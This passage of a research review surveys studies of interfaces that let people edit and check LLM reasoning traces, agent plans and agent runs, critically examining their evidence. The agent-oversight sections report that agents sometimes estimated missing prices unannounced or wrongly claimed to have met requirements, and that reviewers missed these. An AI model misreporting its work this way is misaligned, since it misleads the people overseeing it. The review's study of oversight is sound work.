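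Even the higher ratings may not be due to the editable assumptions. Unlike the chat system, Stepwise and Phasewise also let users edit the code and had a side panel where they could ask about the code or query the data without disturbing the main task.

Participants found errors mainly by looking at code and data. Everyone inspected the intermediate tables and variables, and many read the code line by line. Participants queried the data from the side panel 82 times, mostly to understand what it contained. Thirteen people asked the model to explain part of the code, and one learned that the code was replacing missing values with "Unknown". Some participants edited the plan to give themselves something to check, and one added a step that displayed a few groups of records.

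All of these methods need evidence from outside the list of assumptions, and most also need some knowledge of Python. The list can still prompt a user to check the assumptions. One participant tended to accept the fixed assumptions in the chat system but became more critical when assumptions were editable. Another felt less need to validate the work in Stepwise because they had already inspected each step. Validating less is risky when the steps are sound individually but don't fit together.

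### A tree that pauses for the user

*Interactive Reasoning* presents Hippo, a prototype that turns a long reasoning trace into a tree. DeepSeek-R1 generates the trace, and GPT-4o marks its topics and subtopics. Hippo then shows the tree one branch at a time. Users can edit, delete or regenerate any node, or write a prompt to add a branch.

An early version stopped at every node for confirmation, which demanded too much attention. In the version the researchers tested, GPT-4o picks out nodes where the user's preferences or circumstances matter, such as a travel budget. The tree then stops growing until the user replies or skips the question. The software leaves out questions that closely resemble earlier ones. When the user finishes, DeepSeek-R1 writes an answer from the edited reasoning.

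Hovering over a sentence in the answer highlights related nodes in the tree. GPT-4o makes these links by comparing meanings, and *Interactive Reasoning* acknowledges that the links don't show what caused the model to write the sentence. A user who deletes a linked node therefore can't assume that the sentence will change.

Sixteen people tried Hippo and a comparison interface that showed the trace as ordinary, editable text. The study therefore compares two ways of presenting editable reasoning, whereas Kazemitabaar and colleagues compared editable assumptions with fixed ones. Participants considered whether to take over the finances of parents with cognitive decline who want to stay independent, and whether to confront a friend who takes your food and belongings without asking.

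On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the text. Hippo also scored higher on making sense of the reasoning (6.44 against 5.19) and on awareness of its assumptions (6.25 against 4.69). Confidence in the decision was higher with Hippo too (6.06 against 5.06), but the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.049) and was one of nine ratings tested. Ratings for satisfaction with the answer, useful insights and caution in reading the answer didn't differ significantly. Seven participants were more cautious with Hippo and seven were less cautious.

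The experiment can't support the claim in *Interactive Reasoning* that Hippo lets users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous output. The dilemmas have no answer key, the study didn't measure correctness, and nobody counted the errors that participants found or missed. Higher confidence would be a drawback if the reasoning were wrong.

The pauses may have mattered more than the tree. Participants rarely edited a node unless Hippo paused for input, and when using the plain text, only four added their own experiences or opinions. One knew the text was editable but didn't know where to start. However, the study tested the tree, the pauses and the links together, so their separate effects are unknown.

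Hippo also sometimes paused in the wrong place. After the study, a neuroscientist used it to ask how the brain consolidates memories. It stopped to ask for clarification where the trace called the mechanism of reactivation "a bit fuzzy", but the neuroscientist wasn't confused about that and didn't want to add anything. Another participant took frequent requests for confirmation as a sign that the model wasn't very good.

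### Pruning and grafting

*Vis-CoT* tests editing on problems that mostly have right answers. Users can flag a bad step, add one of their own (grafting), or remove a step and everything that follows from it (pruning).

In the worked example, a farmer has 15 cows and 23 chickens, sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens, and the question is how many legs are on the farm. The model correctly counts 36 cow legs and 62 chicken legs, 98 in all, but then adds two for the farmer. The user prunes that step, which leaves 98 as the answer.

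For an ordinary trace, the graph shows only the order of the steps, because the software connects each step to the next whether or not the second depends on the first. If the mistake had been in the number of cows, pruning that step would also have removed the correct number of chickens, because the model worked it out later.

The researchers tested Vis-CoT using Llama-2-70B-Chat and 24 participants, most of whom had a background in computing. In the comparison condition, participants could read the trace but could only accept it or regenerate the whole solution. The reported accuracy was 91.7% with Vis-CoT and 74.8% without it on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several steps of reasoning, accuracy was 94.1% with Vis-CoT and 79.5% without it. On 100 planning tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, the figures were 92.0%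 and 68.0%. Participants also rated their trust in the system at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8.

However, *Vis-CoT* doesn't report how many people were in each group, how many problems each person attempted, or any margins of error or significance tests. The researchers say they used the official GSM8K test set, which has 1,319 problems. At the reported average of 285 seconds per task, completing them all once with Vis-CoT would take more than 100 hours, so participants may well have seen only a sample of unknown size. On StrategyQA and the planning tasks, people judged whether the reasoning was valid, but the paper doesn't report whether they knew which system had produced it. Its citation for the "reversal curse", a known weakness of language models, leads to a paper about audio-visual events, which suggests carelessness. The reported figures are therefore weak evidence of what editing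 achieves.

The accuracy figures for people editing Llama 2's reasoning are also out of date. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B gets 95.3% right on the same GSM8K test set with an ordinary reasoning trace and no human help, which is higher than people reached with Llama 2.

### How much to rerun after an edit

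In Stepwise and Phasewise, changing an early assumption regenerates everything below it and discards any edits made there. The software keeps the old version in a separate tab, but participants still disliked losing their work. One was surprised that an earlier edit had vanished, and some avoided changing early steps for this reason, even though an early mistake can affect everything after it. One participant wanted the software to highlight the parts that an edit had made invalid and leave the rest alone.

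Step-by-step editing is easier with database queries because each clause has a distinct job. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a system that turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. STEPS uses fixed rules to translate each clause into a plain sentence, such as "Keep the records where month is January", and lists the sentences in the order the database runs the clauses. If the user changes a sentence, STEPS replaces the corresponding clause and adjusts the rest of the query only where the new clause requires it. It makes simple substitutions directly and uses a small model for more complicated changes.

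For less orderly reasoning, the software needs a record of what depends on what. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) keeps one for business decisions discussed by several agents. In the paper's opening example, a company cuts the budget for a product launch from 100 million to 40 million. The plan to win customers through paid ads is no longer affordable, but the case for regional partnerships still holds because it has independent support. The software follows the links from the edit and stops wherever a conclusion's support hasn't changed.

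Manivannan tested this on 600 computer-generated graphs. The method found the same affected items as a full recheck while inspecting 14.6% of the items, compared with 59.8% for inspecting everything downstream of the edit. But the method needs a complete record of the links. When Manivannan deleted 10% of the links and turned off the option of a full rerun, it found the exact set of affected items in only 60% of cases. A missed item would still appear valid on the screen.

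Selective reruns showed a different problem in a pilot with 12 invented business cases, run on a GPT-5.6 model. They produced a valid new decision in six cases and no decision in the other six, while full reruns produced a valid new decision every time. The software had correctly identified what to update, but hadn't given the model enough of the unchanged constraints and criteria to reach a decision. No people took part in either test, so it is unknown whether selective reruns make users more willing to correct early steps.

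### Which designs researchers have compared

The best evidence on measured correctness comes from database queries. With a simulated user who found every error and corrected it perfectly, STEPS raised the share of fully correct queries from 57.6% to 97.9%. That is an upper limit. Tian and colleagues also ran a study with 24 people, who completed almost twice as many tasks correctly with STEPS as they did in the same time with DIY, where users correct a query through drop-down menus. They completed almost four times as many as with MISP, which asks users multiple-choice questions.

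*SQLucid* (2024) extends STEPS by highlighting the data that each sentence refers to and showing the query's result after every step. Thirty people, half of whom had never used SQL, had ten minutes with each of three tools to work through eight tasks. Of the queries they completed, 85% were correct with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. All three tools used the same model to generate queries, so a better model doesn't explain the difference. In this study, editing explained steps worked better than menus or multiple-choice questions. Because all three tools allowed corrections, the study did not measure how much editing adds to reading the steps. The query model was also much weaker than those of 2026, which leave fewer errors to correct.

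Query steps have an advantage over a reasoning trace because fixed rules produce the explanation from the query itself, so the sentence a user reads describes what the database will do. The user can also look at the records each step returns.

Schröppel tests the format of reasoning traces more directly. One group saw ordinary traces from Llama 3.3 70B. The other saw separate steps, each with a stated goal, its premises and a partial result, and could click to see which earlier steps each one relied on. When a participant commented on a faulty step, the model kept the steps before it and regenerated the rest. The analysis covered 80 people, who each judged four mathematics solutions, two right and two wrong.

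The group with structured steps rated the system as more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69), but didn't judge the solutions more accurately. They were right about 62% of them, compared with 68% for the group with ordinary traces, when guessing would give 50%. Only 13 of the 37 people with structured steps correctly identified a mistake, compared with 24 of 43 in the other group. Among those who did, feedback led to a correct solution for 36% of the wrong answers with structured steps and 60% with ordinary traces. The differences in judgement and correction weren't significant, so the study doesn't show that structure does harm, though it does show that people can prefer a format without becoming better at checking it. Schröppel suspects that length was a problem, because the structured solutions were about three times as long. *Improving Human Verification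 of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) also compares formats, including a graph, but for displays meant to help people spot errors, which a later section covers.

Other design choices have had weaker tests. Stepwise and Phasewise differ in step size, but also in how they arrange assumptions and how much of the task they show at once. Neither led to measurably better results. Hippo's tree improved ratings on questions without right answers. None of these studies compared users who could edit the stated assumptions with users who could only read them in an otherwise identical interface.

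## Interfaces for editing plans and agent workflows

Editing a plan carries risks that editing a reasoning trace does not, because agents act on the plan. Suppose the pharmacist's question goes to a team of agents. One searches for the limit on the product label, another extracts the dose from the trial report, a third converts the dose and compares it with the limit, and a fourth enters the result in the patient's record. The conversion depends on the extraction, so deleting or renaming one step can leave another without its input. Each step also goes to an agent with particular tools, and even a well-worded step will fail if its agent lacks the right ones, for example if an agent that only calculates has to look up a label. The last step changes the patient's record, so if the pharmacist corrects the dose in the plan after that step has run, the wrong entry stays in the record until somebody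 removes it.

### Three axes of plan editing

He et al. compared ways of editing plans in AMBIPOM, the prototype that displays their plan graphs. GPT-4o writes the plan, and four agents carry it out, one each for code, mathematics, web search and common sense. Each step appears as a card showing its task, agent, and named inputs and outputs. After the step runs, the card also shows how the agent did it, including any search terms or code.

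The researchers sort edits along three axes. Mode is whether the user changes the graph directly or describes the change in words for the planner to carry out. Scope is whether a written request covers the whole plan or only a part the user has selected. Level separates small edits (such as adding a step, removing a link or choosing another agent) from merging and splitting, which users can do by hand or leave to the model.

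When users edit a plan directly, only the parts they edit change, but rewiring a large graph by hand is slow. A written request to the planner is quicker, but the planner may alter something the user never mentioned. Selecting the part to change limits that risk, provided the new part still fits the rest of the plan.

### Fitting a revised part into an unchanged plan

Suppose the pharmacist selects the conversion step and asks the planner to work out the number of doses per day first. The software finds the links between the selected step and the rest of the plan. The value "stated_dose" comes in from the extraction, and "grams_per_day" goes out to the comparison. The software sends the planner the selected step, these links and the request. It leaves out the rest of the plan and the earlier conversation, because He and colleagues found that extra detail could lead to badly formatted output.

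The planner can replace the step with any number of new ones, as long as they use "stated_dose" and produce "grams_per_day". It gives them negative numbers so that they can't be confused with existing steps. The software then reconnects the links, or rejects the revision if the inputs and outputs don't match. If P is the old plan and S the selected part, the result is

planner(S, request) ⊕ (P \ S)

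where P \ S is everything outside the selection and ⊕ means joining the two parts again.

New steps can use the expected field names but give them different meanings. If they put milligrams into "grams_per_day", they would still fit, but the comparison would be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Fixed links also rule out some repairs. A dose based on body weight needs the patient's weight, but no link brings that into the selected step, so the pharmacist would have to select a larger part of the plan or add the link by hand.

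### Whether more editing tools helped people

He et al. tested AMBIPOM with 13 volunteers from an industry research lab, all of whom used language models at least daily. Each person worked on eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, starting from a supplied plan that could contain errors. For four questions, they could only make small direct edits and write requests covering the whole plan. For the other four, they could also write requests about a selected part, and merge or split steps.

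| Measure | Basic tools | All tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37 of 52 (71%) | 33 of 52 (63%) |
| Essential steps present in the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Mean time per question | 8.2 min | 8.3 min |
| Mental effort of direct edits, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Mental effort of written requests, out of 7 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The extra tools made editing feel easier but didn't lead to more correct answers. The difference of four answers could easily be due to chance. Both versions allowed editing, and the researchers don't report how often the supplied plans would have succeeded unedited, so the study can't show whether editing helped.

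The finished plans contained nearly all the essential steps, yet about three in ten answers were wrong even with the basic tools. So some of these errors must have had a cause other than a missing step, such as a bad link or a mistake by the agent carrying out the plan. The true error rate may be higher, because the graders accepted any plausible amount for questions about university tuition.

Seven of the 13 participants preferred having the model merge or split steps when they wanted to change a plan's structure. Nobody chose manual editing as their favourite method overall, but people still relied on it to fix details after the model had made a larger change. One participant compared asking for a new plan to "rolling a dice". Ten usually inspected the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early to see what failed. As the sessions went on, participants checked intermediate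 results less and accepted more answers that merely looked plausible.

### How well the model revises a plan

In a separate benchmark without human participants, He and colleagues broke 200 sound plans in various ways to produce 1,150 faulty ones, each with a written repair instruction. They compared four repair methods, in which the planner rewrote the whole plan, rewrote only the selected part, rewrote the selected part with the whole plan as context, or wrote a list of small edits for the software to apply. For the mathematics questions, they also ran the repaired plans and checked the answers.

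| Repair needed | Whole plan | Selected part | Selected part, whole plan in view | List of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% | 27% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Assign another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% | 86% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% | 17% |
| All repairs | 84% | 55% | 66% | 55% |

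These percentages leave out revisions that the software couldn't apply. Few revisions of a selected part failed this way, but 53 of the 250 edit lists contained an invalid operation. Counting those lists as failures lowers the last figure from 55% to about 44%. Each edit in a list depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can spoil the rest.

Rewriting a selected part of the plan worked well when only one step needed new wording, but badly when the repair affected how steps connected. Giving the planner the whole plan raised its success rate at adding a step from 13% to 38%. Allowing it to change the links at the edge of the selection, without giving it the rest of the plan, did not change that rate and lowered overall accuracy from 55% to 19%. Access to the rest of the plan seems to help the planner more than the ability to change the links.

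Rewriting the whole plan caused little of the damage participants feared. On average, 97% to 100% of the steps that needed no change stayed the same, depending on the type of repair. However, the benchmark's instructions identified the faulty steps by number and described the repair exactly, which a user who is unsure what is wrong can't do.

The researchers also tested 51 plans in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had made its own mistakes, with GPT-5.4 acting as the user. Requests about the whole plan repaired 20 of the plans, while requests about a selected part repaired one. The mistakes were often spread over several steps, so no single selection covered them.

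### Stepping in while the agents work

Some faults appear only when a step produces a result. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan inside a researcher's own project document as a list of steps. The user can assign each step to the agent or themselves, and can edit a step's output before the next step uses it. In the worked example, a fictional researcher opens the results of a literature search, removes papers from a less relevant venue and adds ones the agent missed. Later steps then use the edited list. If she changes a step to look for authors instead of papers, Cocoa replaces later steps that no longer make sense. This keeps the plan coherent, but some users wanted to keep the old steps because their results were still useful.

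Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface, both running the same GPT-4o agent, on open questions from their own projects. They gave their ability to steer the system a median rating of 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and deleted about 16% of the items the agent found. The study didn't measure whether the results were more accurate, and judging whether a paper is relevant is partly subjective.

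In the lab study of Cocoa, nearly all participants gave every step to the agent, partly because they had little time. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own research, they kept more steps for themselves, particularly deep reading and strategic decisions.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. The user edits a list of steps and must accept it before work begins. For example, if the plan is to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official one can change the site to Microsoft's. During the run, the user can pause the agents, take control of their browser and then hand it back. The software also requests approval before actions it classes as irreversible.

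In a test on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, agents running on GPT-4o completed 30.3% of the tasks on their own. They completed 51.9% when GPT-4o also simulated a user who had a human-written plan for each question. The increase doesn't measure the value of plan editing by itself, because the simulated user could also help agents that were stuck and sometimes gave away the answer. It also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agents gave none.

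Twelve real users tried Magentic-UI in a study that didn't measure accuracy. Most edited the plan before the run, usually to add preferences. Three complained that the agents hadn't applied their changes. Four asked for a way to change a completed step and continue from there, since pausing helps only if the user notices the problem in time. One participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site but decided to trust it anyway, leaving an error they could have fixed.

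### Going back to an earlier message

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers return to an earlier point in a run, the kind of return those four users wanted. It works much like LangGraph's saved runs, except that the developer goes back to a message between agents and edits it.

One of their test questions was how many at-bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks had in the 1977 season. The lead agent told the web agent to identify the player and report the number, but the web agent misread the table. A participant replaced the lead agent's message with an instruction to sort the table by walks and read the first row. The new message specified actions the web agent could carry out, so it no longer had to work out how to find the player.

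Eight people, all experienced with language models, each had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer. They started with a list of the errors that other participants had found. Only two succeeded. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, but a model responding to a late edit still receives all the earlier messages and may follow those instead.

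Some edits failed because participants asked for things the agents couldn't do. The web agent handles one action per instruction, so a sensible request to visit three websites didn't work. Participants also struggled to tell whether a change in the agents' behaviour came from an edit or from the randomness of a new run. Running the same edit several times would help separate the two.

When a user goes back to an earlier step, AGDebugger returns the web agent to its earlier page and scroll position, but it can't reverse some of the agents' effects, such as a sent email. A late correction may therefore need a further step to undo them.

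### Showing what a coding plan takes for granted

Plans for coding agents can be long, and much of the detail is there for the agent. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, designed to show developers which parts of a plan deserve their attention. The extension tells the agent to list the assumptions behind its plan and label each by its support: evidence in the code, a named outside source, a test that the agent will run later, or no support at all. An assumption without evidence in the code must come with a planned test or a statement of what happens if it is false.

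The plan also lists what the agent inspected, what it couldn't reach, its main decisions and the alternatives it rejected. Each phase ends with acceptance criteria. Some give a command to run and the expected result, while others, such as whether a page looks right, need a person's judgement. Technical detail stays hidden until the developer opens it. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or decision, edit the text or add a criterion, then send the plan back for revision. Coding starts only when the developer accepts the plan.

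Sixteen developers each planned two features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the agent's own plan mode. Half used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without further human help.

| Outcome | Agent's own plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
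| Requests, questions and comments | 54 | 83 |
| … about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| … about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| … about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Participants' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Mean cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

With Waypoint, participants made more comments on matters that could affect the software. For instance, one asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days with the remaining time shown, and the finished software did this. Participants also felt more in control and more willing to let the agent proceed, but they didn't score significantly better on a short quiz testing their understanding of the code and the plan.

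The extra review made no difference to the main test of correctness. All 32 implementations passed every test of the features' required behaviour, and so did 16 that agents produced without a plan, so the experiment couldn't show whether Waypoint helps developers prevent failures. The tests did miss some faults. One implementation from the ordinary plan mode left out the planned web and mobile interfaces and still passed.

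Waypoint's instructions to the agent, rather than the developer's review, may explain much of the difference in followed requests. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in the ordinary plan mode concerned planned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, and Waypoint tells the agent to work through the acceptance criteria and record evidence for each one. Felder and colleagues tested Waypoint as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the review.

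### Which faults each system lets a user fix

The systems differ most in how they handle dependencies and faulty results.

| System | Missing requirement | Wrong dependency | Bad tool choice | Faulty result halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBIPOM | Add a step or ask for one | Redraw the link | Assign another agent | Inspect the output, change the step and rerun it |
| Cocoa | Add or reword a step | Reword the step; the software may replace later ones | Take over the step | Edit the output directly |
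| Magentic-UI | Edit the plan before or during the run | Reword the steps | Name another site or method | Pause and take over the browser |
| AGDebugger | Edit the task or an instruction | Edit the message containing the plan | Ask for another method | Go back, edit the message and rerun |
| Waypoint | Comment or add a criterion | Comment on or edit the phase | Reject the decision | No review step during the run |

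Only AMBIPOM draws dependencies as links that a user can change. The plans in Cocoa and Magentic-UI are lists, which are easier to read but don't show whether step five uses the result of step two or step four. Cocoa offers the simplest repair for a faulty result, because the user can correct it directly. In AGDebugger, the user has to find the right message first, and the two runs in its study contained 71 and 90 messages.

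The choice of interface also depends on which faults the planner makes. When He and colleagues had three models write plans for the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read. GPT-4o mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5 mini produced 5. Most of the faults were wrong links or mismatched variables. Software can catch many of these without a person's help, for example by warning that a step has no connection to the rest.

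A missing requirement is harder for software to detect because the plan can be complete and consistent without it. Felder and colleagues interviewed a developer who had received a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction described only in another team's wiki. Checking the links between steps wouldn't have revealed the problem. A statement that the agent hadn't seen the wiki might have alerted a reader, but only one who knew that the wiki mattered.

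## Whether people notice the wrong step

Somebody has to notice a fault before any of these repairs can begin. Two rates measure how well people do this. The detection rate is the share of wrong steps or answers that a reader flags, which is the d in the earlier formula for the value of a review. The false alarm rate is the share of correct steps or answers that the reader flags by mistake. A false alarm does no harm if the reader looks again and leaves the step alone, but it can lead to a damaging edit.

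The invented readers in this table show why a study needs to report both rates. The last three columns give the share of answers each reader would judge correctly, depending on how many out of ten are wrong.

| Reader | Detection rate | False alarm rate | 9 of 10 wrong | 5 of 10 wrong | 1 of 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
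| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully | 80% | 10% | 81% | 85% | 89% |

Only the careful reader can tell right answers from wrong ones, but when nine in ten answers are wrong, that reader scores lower than someone who rejects everything unread. A better measure is the difference between how often a reader rejects wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. That difference is 70 percentage points for the careful reader and zero for the others.

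### Four displays of the same solution

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* describes an experiment with 129 undergraduates at two US universities. The researchers dropped four whose average times suggested guessing or distraction, leaving 125. Each student judged ten solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and had to name the faulty step in any solution they rejected.

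Each student saw only one of four formats. The plain trace was ordinary text. The interactive trace showed one step at a time and gave each quantity its own colour. The program-like display turned the steps into lines of pseudo-code and tracked the variables. The graph showed quantities as nodes, linked by the operations between them. All the formats except the plain trace also showed the problem and a summary of its figures beside the solution.

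| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step named | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trace | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive trace | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program-like display | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The first column, which the paper's abstract calls an error detection rate, also includes solutions that were right. Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one, so rejecting everything would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The researchers chose this mix to cover nine types of error without tiring people. With only one right solution per student and about 31 students per format, the false alarm rates are too uncertain to show whether the better groups were better at spotting errors or just more likely to reject solutions.

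The second column is stronger evidence, because rejecting everything doesn't help a student name the faulty step. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time at best. Students identified the faulty step more often with all three interactive formats than with the plain trace, and the difference was clearest for the graph (p < 0.001). No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper also reports identical overall test results for accuracy, error location and time, which looks like a copying mistake.

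The advantage may come from features that the three interactive formats shared and the plain trace lacked, rather than from the graph itself, because the three formats didn't differ significantly in accuracy. One problem describes a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. If a step used 10 feet as the width, a student with the summary alongside could see the mismatch without having to find or remember the figure.

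### Planted errors and natural ones

The errors in this experiment came from an existing dataset in which researchers had planted them. Planting lets an experimenter know where the error is and show the same one in every format. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) takes the same approach with 42 traces in six formats, because natural errors are hard to control across formats. For questions that require facts from several documents, its researchers planted errors only in the two formats where they could change a fact cleanly. Such experiments therefore tend to test errors that are easy to plant.

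A planted error is usually the only one in its trace, whereas a real trace may contain several, some of which the model later corrects. The mix of error types also differs. Missing steps made up one in nine of the students' errors, but evidence discussed below suggests they are the most common error in some real traces.

The problems were also easy for the people checking them. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, so an undergraduate could often find the error by redoing the calculation. The researchers reply, correctly, that checking a solution is a different task from producing one, as reviewing code is from writing it. But people often use a model for work they can't quickly do themselves, and then they have no answer of their own to compare with the model's.

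The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the formats compare than of how many errors people would catch elsewhere. Even the ranking of the formats may not hold in other settings. In Schröppel's experiment, where half the solutions were right, people shown structured steps were no better at judging the solutions than people shown ordinary traces.

### Automatic flags on long traces

Reasoning models can produce traces of a hundred steps or more. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, gave nine experienced users a faulty trace and asked them to find and explain the errors. Many found such traces too long, repetitive and badly organised. Four couldn't connect conclusions to their premises, because the model kept branching off and revising what it had written earlier. Some users started their search with the model's plan, some with its main assumptions, and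 some looked for repetition as a sign that the model was running into difficulty.

The researchers then built ReasonDiag, which flags suspicious steps and draws red arcs from each one to the later steps that depend on it. The software splits a trace into sentences, sets aside those with nothing to check, and uses a model to link each remaining sentence to its premises. It then runs two checks:

- The fact check searches the web for evidence about a claim and shows the user what supports or contradicts it. If the sources conflict or the search finds nothing, the software flags the claim.
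- The logic check uses a model to translate a conclusion and its premises into formal statements. A program called Z3 then tests whether the conclusion follows.

In one example, a trace gives the launch year of the Hubble Space Telescope as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The fact check can catch the wrong year, but a logic check alone would miss it because the subtraction is correct.

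Chen and colleagues tested the flags on 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences, which a team had labelled by hand. Averaged over the traces, ReasonDiag found 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. ReasonDiag did worst on a trace with 154 checkable sentences, where it caught every error but only one flag in twenty was correct. Some false flags occur because even a small unstated assumption can trigger the logic check. About 44% of the false flags spread from an earlier step that the software had wrongly flagged.

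The researchers accept more false flags to miss fewer errors. They argue that after a missed error the reader has to go back through the whole trace, while a false flag takes only one extra look. This is reasonable if readers dismiss the false flags, but a reader who trusts them may change steps that were correct.

Sixteen people recruited from a university used ReasonDiag on two faulty traces. A mathematics student started from the final answer of a 97-step calculation and followed the red links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another participant examined the question about the 1977 Yankees that AGDebugger's users had also worked on. He noticed that the model had first written "I'm not sure" about a player's statistics and later treated them as fact without any new evidence.

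On a seven-point scale, participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging correctness. Some found the links hard to follow when many crossed, and one said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". The study had no comparison group, and the paper doesn't report how many errors people found. The ratings therefore can't support the paper's claim that ReasonDiag works better than reading plain text, just as Hippo's ratings couldn't show that its users caught more errors.

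### Finding errors in an agent's run

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, measured how well people detect errors made by agents that browse the web. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI to carry out several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Many people looked mainly at the final result, or examined the steps only if the result seemed odd.

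The second study compared three ways of summarizing finished runs of an agent that used GPT-4o. The flowchart design showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design gave a written justification, with links to screenshots of the evidence. The specification design listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, also with screenshots.

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Mean time |
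|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 390 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

People caught the most errors with the specification, but they also spent the longest on it. Each design had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong answer at least once because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that it misread the page.

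In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full record of the run. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant evidence. The comparison condition showed the ordinary record. Twelve new participants judged four answers from a GPT-5 agent in each condition, two right and two wrong. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

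| Outcome | Ordinary record | With specification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published percentages. People caught just over half of the wrong answers in either condition. They caught them about 0.65 standard deviations faster with the specification, though with so few people the true difference could be zero. But when they missed an error with the specification, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident in their mistake. The size of that difference is very uncertain because it is based on only 11 missed errors in each condition.

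The ticks may have encouraged this confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could verify individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

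### How reasoning can persuade

The agent studies gave every participant some record of the process, so they couldn't test whether seeing the reasoning helps more than seeing only the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included a group that saw only the answer. The problems were hard science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who would know the basics but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

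Each of the five groups had 25 people. One saw only the answer, one also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. The other two saw explanations that another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Gap, in points |
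|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 6 |
| Full trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 15 |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 16 |
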